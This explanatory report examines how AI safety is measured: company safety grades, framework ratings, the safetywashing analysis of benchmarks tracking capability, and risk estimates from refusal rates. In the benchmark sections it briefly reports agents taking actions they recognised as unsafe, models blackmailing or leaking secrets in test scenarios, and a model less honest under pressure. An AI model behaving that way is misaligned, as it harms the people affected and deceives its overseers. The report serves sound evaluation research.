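The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public sources, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, to which five replied. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged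 the six domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Best domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Information sharing, B+ | Existential safety, D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Information sharing, B- | Existential safety, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | Information sharing, B- | Existential safety, D |
| Meta | D+ | Safety frameworks, C- | Existential safety, F |
| Z.ai | D- | Current harms, C- | Three domains, F |
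| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Current harms, C- | Two domains, F |
| xAI | F | Safety frameworks and information sharing, D | Three domains, F |
| DeepSeek | F | Current harms and information sharing, D- | Four domains, F |
| Mistral | F | Information sharing, D- | Five domains, F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The three leading companies therefore did best at sharing information and worst at preparing for the most extreme risks. The overall grade weights these two areas equally. Leaving out information sharing would lower Anthropic's average by roughly 0.2 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, but its grade would still be a C+.

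The index mixes all three kinds of measurement. The information sharing domain measures disclosure, and the risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out rather than promised. "Current harms" comes closest to measuring risk, since reviewers considered reported incidents as well as benchmark scores. xAI failed this domain after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make nude images of others, including minors. The institute warned that by relying on benchmarks and documented incidents, it probably understates the extent of harm.

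Even with wider evidence, the institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful, which it called "a significant limitation given the high stakes". The index also leaves out how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company with poor weight security therefore loses points in the White House study, unless it claims its security is good, but not in the index.

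A few indicators are hard to defend as measures of safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company's position on the ban need not reflect how careful it is. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed or how much these indicators affected the grades.

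#### Broken promises and high grades

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said on the index's web page that companies were now planning to release systems even when this was "demonstrably unsafe".

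Yet Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous edition, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest in that domain. The reviewers graded present practice against an absolute standard, and a detailed framework that has become weaker can still be better than none. A high grade is therefore not evidence that a company kept its promises. To measure that, a scorer would have to record each promise when the company makes it and judge the company against the original wording, even after the company changes the text.

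#### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last. The company told AFP that the index's framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but got no answer to its survey.

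Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One, for instance, is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer that lets people download the whole model can hardly prevent this. The three Chinese companies in the index also make open models, and all of them finished in the bottom half.

However, the inability to keep safeguards in place is a risk of open models, so dropping the question would hide that risk. The objection also doesn't explain Mistral's other results. Safety benchmarks are as easy to run on open models as on closed ones, and the panel found that Mistral did badly on them. Openness also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a policy to protect whistleblowers. A fairer index might grade open and closed models separately on the few indicators where the difference matters, but Mistral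 would probably still do poorly on the rest.

### Ratings of the written plans

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the frontier safety frameworks themselves. Its researchers assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and assigns responsibility for risks. A company scores 0 per cent if its framework doesn't mention a criterion and 100 per cent if it has implemented the criterion in an exemplary way (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

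In July 2025 no company scored above 35 per cent. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in October 2024. DeepMind objected that the ratings did not take all its safety efforts into account. The objection is fair, because the ratings are based on companies' written frameworks. Meta's written plan had improved a great deal relative to DeepMind's, but this doesn't establish that its models had become safer than DeepMind's.

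Here are the scores for the four companies that appear in all three schemes:

| Company | White House promises, to December 2024 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Index, frameworks only, July 2026 | Index, overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | C- | D+ |

OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on the White House promises and lower in the other assessments. Google scores higher than Meta except in SaferAI's ratings. The assessments were made up to 18 months apart, so some of these reversals may reflect real changes. The assessments differ more on how good the companies are in absolute terms. OpenAI's scores of 83 and 33 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. The 83 per cent means it had published acceptable evidence on most of the White House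 promises, and the 33 per cent means its written plan was far from what SaferAI considers good risk management.

Wang and colleagues, for example, gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming because it had used internal and external testers and covered every type of risk on the White House's list. Expert reviewers for the 2026 index gave it only a C+ for risk assessment, although they considered its testing the broadest in the industry. They objected that nearly all companies lack independent review of their tests. OpenAI had also disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model, a detail that a yes-or-no question about external testing would miss.

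Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top in all three schemes, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. All three rely heavily on company documents, and the Future of Life Institute assessed the frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own panel did the grading. A company that writes well about safety could score well in all three without being unusually safe.

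### Who published a framework after Seoul

Counting how many of the Seoul signatories kept their promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 takes some care, though the promise looks easy to check.

Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had published frameworks since Seoul. This total doesn't measure how many of the 16 original signatories kept the promise on time. Nvidia has a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but was not among the original 16. The total also combines companies that met the deadline with those that, like xAI, finished their frameworks later.

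The 2026 index covers nine companies, including seven of the original 16 signatories, and provides firmer evidence on those seven. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, had not, and were almost 16 months late. So at most 14 of the 16 signatories had published by then, and probably fewer.

A published framework shows that a company wrote down a plan and was willing to let outsiders read it. Critics can quote the plan when the company acts differently, and employees can appeal to it. But the plans differ so much that counting them hides most of the important differences. METR notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. xAI's framework contains numerical thresholds, but the index's reviewers found no procedure that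 connects crossing one to a decision about release, and they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Publishing a framework also doesn't show that the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" because Anthropic said so in the survey. The four companies that later weakened their pause pledges still count as having published a framework, so their record on this part of the Seoul promise is unchanged.

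A company without a published framework may still have taken safety measures. The same reviewers credited Z.ai with some meaningful preparations for incidents and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. But outsiders can't judge whether Z.ai's private preparations are adequate, and both Z.ai and Mistral failed to keep their promise to publish a framework.

### Whether scores change what companies do

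The institute hopes the index will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its two-page summary. There is reasonable evidence that companies have disclosed more since the first scores appeared. Siméon Campos, who leads SaferAI, told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, found that xAI and Meta had moved towards structured frameworks and that more companies had tested for severe risks.

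It is much less clear that the scores caused this. The companies had promised frameworks at Seoul, and new laws in the European Union and American states were about to require more from them. The 2026 index itself links the fuller frameworks to these legal deadlines. Greater openness can also be temporary. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not for the latest one.

The White House study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it scored the companies only once. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify which actions they would not have taken without it. Without this information, a company gets as much credit for a bug bounty it was already running as for one it started because of its commitment.

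A scorer could test the effect of scoring more directly. It could write 40 new questions about safety practices, pick 20 at random, and tell the companies that it would grade them on those 20 in a year. It would collect public evidence on all 40 at the start and end of the year. If the companies improved much more on the announced 20, the scoring probably caused the difference. Some of the questions would have to cover things that outsiders can observe without the company's help, such as how quickly it fixes a reported fault, to show whether the companies had changed their conduct or only what they publish.

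Ranking Digital Rights, an older index that has scored telecommunications and technology companies on their respect for users' rights since 2015, offers some evidence about how such pressure can work. Wang and colleagues cite a study of its 2018 edition by Kogen, who read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. Although this doesn't show that AI companies have become safer, it suggests that a score may work more by helping campaigners than by directly embarrassing executives.

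The pause pledges are the most discouraging case. Outsiders were already grading the leading companies when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and the prospect of a worse grade did not prevent it. The grades may have deterred other retreats that nobody heard about, but there is no good evidence of this. The index did make the change easier to see across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the broken pledges in its headline, ahead of any of the grades.

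## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index took benchmark scores into account, and developers publish many more in their system cards. Some of these scores rise whenever a model's knowledge or reasoning improves. Suppose a developer trains a larger model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including on a benchmark of popular misconceptions, and announces that the model is "more truthful". The new model may well produce fewer false statements, but the developer did no safety work to achieve this, and the same gain in knowledge could make the model more useful to someone planning an attack.

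Safetywashing means presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how many safety benchmarks allow it. They think it can happen without bad faith. A company may do it to look responsible, but a researcher may also describe ordinary work as safety work to win a grant, and people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. Ren and colleagues want researchers to aim for "differential" progress, meaning improvements in safety relative to a model's other abilities.

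### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. Score a set of models on capability benchmarks. The study used 12, including MMLU, which asks exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.
2. Put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Combine each model's 12 scores into one capabilities score.
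4. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, turning the scale round if necessary so that higher means safer.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores across the models.

The third step uses principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the benchmarks that spreads the models out as far as possible. The list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and the squares of the weights add up to 1:

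capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

If there were only two benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other would score 0.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked why they had not simply averaged the benchmarks. adamk replied that their method gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate the models, but suspected that an average would lead to very similar results.

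The fifth step uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank, and n is the number of models, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent.

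Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, which are trained only to continue a text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The capabilities score explained 70.8 per cent of the variance in the chat models' capability benchmark results and 78.3 per cent in the base models', so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The average correlation between the chat models' capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks correlated at exactly that rate, the capabilities score would explain (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variance, or about 70 per cent, which is close to the actual 70.8 per cent.

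Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability as strongly is hard to tell apart from them. For comparison, Ren and colleagues mention that the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. They count any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

These cut-offs are rough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value from about zero to 70 per cent. That range treats the models as independent, but several come from the same families, so the real range is probably wider. The highest figures are more reliable, since a measured 82 per cent suggests a true value between about 60 and 93 per cent.

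### What tracked capability in 2024

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The table gives some of the results for chat models, where a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
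| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
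| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that is useful for weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench scores correlate with general capability because people prefer an assistant that gets things right. Researchers often use the benchmark to measure alignment with human preferences, so a developer could report better "alignment" just by training a bigger model. The scores had a 79.8 per cent correlation with the computing power used in training, almost the same as their correlation with capability.

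A negative correlation means that the more capable models did worse. A developer can't easily safetywash with the sycophancy test, because making a model more capable would probably lower its score. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scale reversed, so its correlation with capability is about as strong as QuALITY's, but negative. Ren and colleagues consider such a benchmark useful because a developer has to do something specific to improve the score, such as removing the dangerous knowledge or training the model to refuse.

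### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what matters morally, which mostly takes knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why the correlations have opposite signs. The idea is appealing because a model can know what is right without acting on it. Later work on agents also fits this explanation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that in several independent benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

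Even so, Ren and colleagues warn that without measurement such distinctions should "never be relied upon or taken seriously". For example, TruthfulQA was designed to measure a tendency to repeat popular falsehoods, but in their results it tracks capability almost as closely as ETHICS does.

Knowing only that a benchmark measures "bias" or "robustness" is not enough to tell whether its scores correlate positively or negatively with general capability. In one part of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the questions are ambiguous and the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other part, the text contains the missing information. The correlation with capability was −37.3 per cent for the ambiguous part and 76.8 per cent for the other. Tests of resistance to attack also differ in sign. ANLI, which consists of language puzzles that people wrote to fool earlier models, correlated at 81.5 per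 cent, while the correlations for three kinds of jailbreak were all negative.

### Two ways to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to check an answer. There are two common measures, and a lower score is better on both.

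Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and p the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first measure, the Brier score, then has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate. The other measure, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the first part alone. Here are two models with invented numbers:

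| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence in every answer | 60% | 85% |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.01 |
| Refinement part | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0575 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |

Model A's confidence is exactly right and Model B's is off by ten percentage points, but Model B has by far the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Brier scores also tracked accuracy in real models. On MMLU, the chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with their accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5 and 15.2 per cent. A developer who presented a better Brier score as better calibration would therefore mostly be reporting that its new model gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work for comparing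 calibration techniques on a single model.

They recommend RMS calibration error instead, but this metric doesn't measure whether a model's confidence helps users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model A is right 60 per cent of the time and is 60 per cent confident in every answer, so a doctor using it can't tell which answers to check. Suppose Model C is also right 60 per cent of the time, but is 90 per cent confident in half of its answers and 30 per cent confident in the rest, and is correct at those rates. Model C is much more useful, yet both models have an RMS calibration error of zero. Only the Brier score, where lower is better, separates them, at 0.15 for Model C and 0.24 for Model A. The part of the Brier score that makes it track accuracy also contains information that users need.

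### What a correlation leaves open

A property can matter a great deal even if it improves with capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers is safer for patients, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues don't deny this. They argue that safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that will persist, and leave those likely to shrink as models improve to the people improving the models.

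This is reasonable as long as the benchmark captures the whole problem. adamk and colleagues concede that a highly correlated benchmark may miss ways the safety property could diverge from capability. A model might answer every TruthfulQA question correctly and still lie when lying would help it achieve a goal, so a perfect score would be a poor reason to stop working on honesty.

A low correlation with general capability does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation of about zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a more realistic example in R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. It can be scored by specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe. Among 20 models, specificity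 had only a 16 per cent correlation with MMLU, but a model that called everything safe would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, which also counts the unsafe records, would give that model only 50 per cent. Balanced accuracy had a 71 per cent correlation with MMLU but is the better measure here, so choosing the measure with the lower correlation would have been a mistake.

Correlations across models can't show why safety scores rise. On LessWrong, the commenter shash42 noted that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. Somebody could also lower a correlation by picking more models with strong safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. adamk thought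 it best to compare models trained in similar ways.

adamk and colleagues hope that researchers will find training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If researchers do, many more safety benchmarks will correlate highly with capability, and in those cases the correlation will be a sign of good safety work.

A correlation across 26 models also does not predict how a safety method will affect any one of them. If a new training method raised a model's TruthfulQA score from 60 to 68 while its capabilities score stayed the same, that would be a real gain, despite the benchmark's 81.2 per cent correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues agree that holding the model constant is a sound way to test a method, but they doubt that people will keep doing it. They write that earlier image recognition researchers had proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later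 work gradually stopped using them.

Even when a new model differs from the old one in many ways, its developer can compare its safety score with the trend across models. Suppose models with the same capabilities score as the old model typically get 60 on a safety benchmark, and models with the same capabilities score as the new one typically get 72. If the developer's safety score rises from 60 to 74, the gain in capability would predict 12 of the 14 points, leaving only 2 above the trend. The developer could publish both the total gain and the part above the trend with little extra work.

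The slope, or how much the score rises for each unit of capability, matters as well as the correlation. Suppose the weakest model scores 50 on a safety benchmark, the strongest scores 52, and the rest fall in between in perfect order of capability. The correlation is 100 per cent, but a two-point gain would be too small to advertise a bigger model, and a safety method that added ten points would stand out. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a steep slope. TruthfulQA has both, and its slope was about a quarter steeper among chat models than among base models.

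The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the slope adds little, because it equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by the spread of the safety scores and divided by the spread of the capability scores, which is the same for every benchmark. adamk accepted that it would have been more natural to report how widely the safety scores vary.

### Tests on newer models

All these figures describe 2024 models, and adamk and colleagues did not expect them to stay the same. TruthfulQA scores, for instance, had been less closely tied to scale among weaker models. They thought the sycophancy figure might change in the same way.

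There is fairly good evidence for a single general capability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance in a set of frontier models' scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, though it cites an analysis with a second component for models strong at coding but weak at vision and maths.

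*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the test. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, discarded eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, and grouped the rest by what they are meant to measure. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other kinds of safety, but the average difference was only 4 percentage points, or 6 among the 26 models released since October 2024. These averages ignore the direction of each correlation, and on privacy and unsafe behaviour the more capable models did worse. The study supports the 2024 finding in general, but much less strongly than a figure such as 82 per cent would suggest.

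Safety looks less like a single quantity than capability does. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) analysed results from eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. One underlying factor explained only 47 per cent of the variance between models. Three factors explained 77 per cent: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so a developer that shows its new model is more truthful has shown almost nothing about whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

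Refusal rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −42 per cent between benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and those that reward answering harmless ones. A developer can raise a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by getting it to refuse more requests of every kind, without making it more capable.

These correlations can be unstable, as results from the agent benchmarks show. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −64 per cent between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, it was 2 per cent. They also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail people or leak secrets. More capable models behaved worse in a group of 21, with a correlation of −44 per cent. In an enlarged group of 40, the correlation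 was only −16 per cent, though that change could be due to chance. The 2024 study had more than seven models, but its middling figures, such as the −49.9 per cent for MACHIAVELLI, should still not be relied on heavily.

### What current system cards report

Developers still report some of these benchmarks as safety results. Desai and colleagues checked recent model releases and found that whenever a developer tested for bias with one of the benchmarks in their study, it used BBQ accuracy, alone or with one other measure. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic lists BBQ under "Safeguards and harmlessness" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

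Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 15 percentage points across all the models and 18 among the newer ones. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reasoning. As models get better at reasoning, they will make fewer such mistakes, whether or not anyone has worked on bias.

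Publishing a BBQ score isn't safetywashing in itself, but it is misleading when a developer presents a higher score as evidence of less bias without checking how much of the gain came from better reasoning. In 2024, Ren and colleagues accused Google DeepMind of a similar mistake, using the unambiguous part of BBQ as a safety measure when BBQ's designers had included that part only for comparison. BBQ is a small part of some system cards, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, which also covers honesty, sabotage and many other subjects.

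xAI reported results on sycophancy and WMDP for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. These were among the benchmarks on which more capable models did worse in 2024, so they are harder to improve by scale alone. But a good WMDP score can still be ambiguous. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a thousand WMDP questions, it refused 666 of them, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A model that refuses gets the same score as one that doesn't know, although a jailbreak might get the answer out of the first.

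A more helpful approach is to report separately what a single score would combine. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. On factual questions, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 questions the older model answered 50 correctly and 20 incorrectly and declined 30, while the newer one answered 58 correctly and 29 incorrectly and declined 13. Anyone who saw only the number of correct answers would conclude that the model had improved by eight points and miss the nine additional incorrect answers.

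## From a benchmark score to an estimate of risk

Suppose a model declines 480 of the 500 harmful requests in a benchmark, a refusal rate of 96 per cent. To estimate risk from this score, its developer would also need to know:

- which harms the 500 requests cover, because a model can refuse to write threats and still help with fraud;
- how often people make such requests in real use;
- how much damage the 20 answers could do;
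- whether the requests resemble real ones, which may be vaguer or spread over several messages.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits they could not observe directly, such as personality. A benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. The score above is good evidence that the model declines these 500 requests. It is weaker evidence that the model declines harmful requests in general, and weaker still that it is safe to release.

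Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide construct validity into several parts. A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover everything important about the property being measured, and ecological validity if they resemble the real setting. Other parts concern how a test relates to other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as an example. If several maths benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). A safety benchmark that mostly tracks general capability lacks discriminant validity.

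A personality test can be valid without estimating how often harm occurs or how severe it is. But if a developer claims that a score shows low risk, the test has to measure both.

Bean and 28 other expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 78 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example, since people can disagree about whether a chatbot that refuses to discuss drug doses is harmless or merely unhelpful. Only 53 per cent of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

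Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can easily read too much into a small gap. If a rival model declined 485 of the 500 requests above, its refusal rate would be 97 per cent, but a difference of five requests could easily be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues also warn against reusing questions just because they are available. The AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a model may do well on requests that researchers wrote to be plainly harmful, but worse on requests from people who are trying to hide what they want.

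These percentages mostly describe tests of ability, because only about 8 per cent of the benchmarks concerned alignment. The judgements were also difficult, and agreement between two reviewers of the same article was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

A 2026 review of 210 AI safety benchmarks found that about four in five tested only for hazards that people already know and understand, such as toxic language. Only two tested for dangers that nobody had foreseen. In 68 per cent of the benchmarks, each test was a single exchange, so these benchmarks would miss a user who obtains dangerous instructions piece by piece over 20 messages.

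For 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed. This share describes only the test's prompts, so it is not an estimate of the probability of harm in real use. It also counts every failure equally. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels, such as a regulation or earlier research. The other 22 relied on their designers' judgement or a language model's ratings, or had no stated basis.

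The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements. They also stopped adding benchmarks once new ones revealed no new patterns, which works better for finding kinds of fault than for estimating how common each one is. Still, even if twice as many benchmarks had a principled severity scale as the reviewers counted, they would make up only 13 per cent of the benchmarks reviewed.

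Tests of AI agents have some of the same gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that 34 of 40 such benchmarks ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and that few weighted failures by severity. Sandboxes are a sensible precaution, because nobody should give an untested agent access to a hospital's real records, but a model may behave differently when the records are real.

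The benchmarks are still useful despite these gaps. Tests of single exchanges are easy to run and repeat, which helps a developer compare two versions of a model, and the known hazards they cover probably cause most of the harm that people suffer from AI today. The gaps become a problem when somebody treats a benchmark score as an estimate of risk.

### Weighting by how often people ask

The reviewers suggest a simple way to add frequency to a refusal rate:

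exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Here, prevalence is the share of real messages that fall into a category, such as violence. The formula estimates how often users will receive harmful answers in that category.

One estimate of risk took refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of risks named in eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and prevalence from *WildChat*, a collection of about a million real conversations. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free, anonymous access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. They collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 and used OpenAI's moderation tool to classify each turn (a message and its reply).

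Here is the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024:

| Category | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Prevalence | Exposures per million turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

For sexual content, the exposure is 0.194 × 0.0593, or about 0.0115. The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by four percentage points, but the exposure to sexual content is almost ten times as high because people ask for it much more often. Sexual content is the largest of the four exposures for all 20 models in the review, between about 5 and 14 times as large as violence. The printed values for these two categories follow from the stated inputs in all 20 rows.

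This weighting preserves the ranking of models within one category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence. It can change the ranking across all four categories, although the reviewers write that it does not. Claude 3 Opus refused an unweighted average of 85 per cent of requests across the four categories, and the smaller version of Llama 3 refused 83 per cent. But Opus has a total exposure of about 20,000 per million turns, compared with 13,700 for Llama, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests. A developer choosing between them could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, depending on whether the categories were weighted by prevalence.

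#### How much depends on the inputs

The prevalence figures vary greatly with the source. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. In ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share, 0.08 per cent of turns were sexual and 0.06 per cent violent. People probably leave out their most embarrassing chats, so these figures may be too low. With the ShareGPT figures, Haiku's exposure per million turns falls to about 155 for sexual content and 91 for violence. Exposure is still higher for sexual content, but by a factor of less than two instead of almost ten.

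The measured rate of toxic messages also depends on the classifier. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05 per cent of WildChat's user messages as toxic and Detoxify flagged 8.12 per cent, but only 3.73 per cent were flagged by both.

The benchmark's categories also don't match those of the moderation tool. AIR-Bench groups harassment with hate speech, while the tool counts it separately, at 0.70 per cent of turns. If no turn is flagged as both, adding harassment raises the prevalence of "hate" from 0.14 to 0.84 per cent and makes the exposure six times as high. The mismatch is more serious for violence. AIR-Bench includes requests about developing weapons, but a tool that flags violent text will also pick up gory fiction, and a model's refusal rate for one is a poor guide to its refusal rate for the other.

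The failure rate may overstate or understate how often people get harmful answers. AIR-Bench gives an ambiguous answer half a point but counts only full refusals towards the refusal rate, so some of the "failures" may be harmless. But people who want a harmful answer often try again. If someone rephrased a sexual request five times and Haiku had an independent 19.4 per cent chance of answering each version, the chance of at least one answer would be 66 per cent.

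Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page, with results for 66 models, marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best scores have bunched near the top. Small differences in score then matter more for exposure to harmful answers. For example, a model with a refusal rate of 99.0 per cent gives harmful answers twice as often as one with a rate of 99.5 per cent.

### Adding severity

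Exposure gives equal weight to an answer about violence and a sexual answer. If a developer considered the answer about violence more than about ten times as harmful, violence would become Haiku's larger risk in the table above. The order of the two categories therefore depends on a judgement about severity, which refusal rates don't measure.

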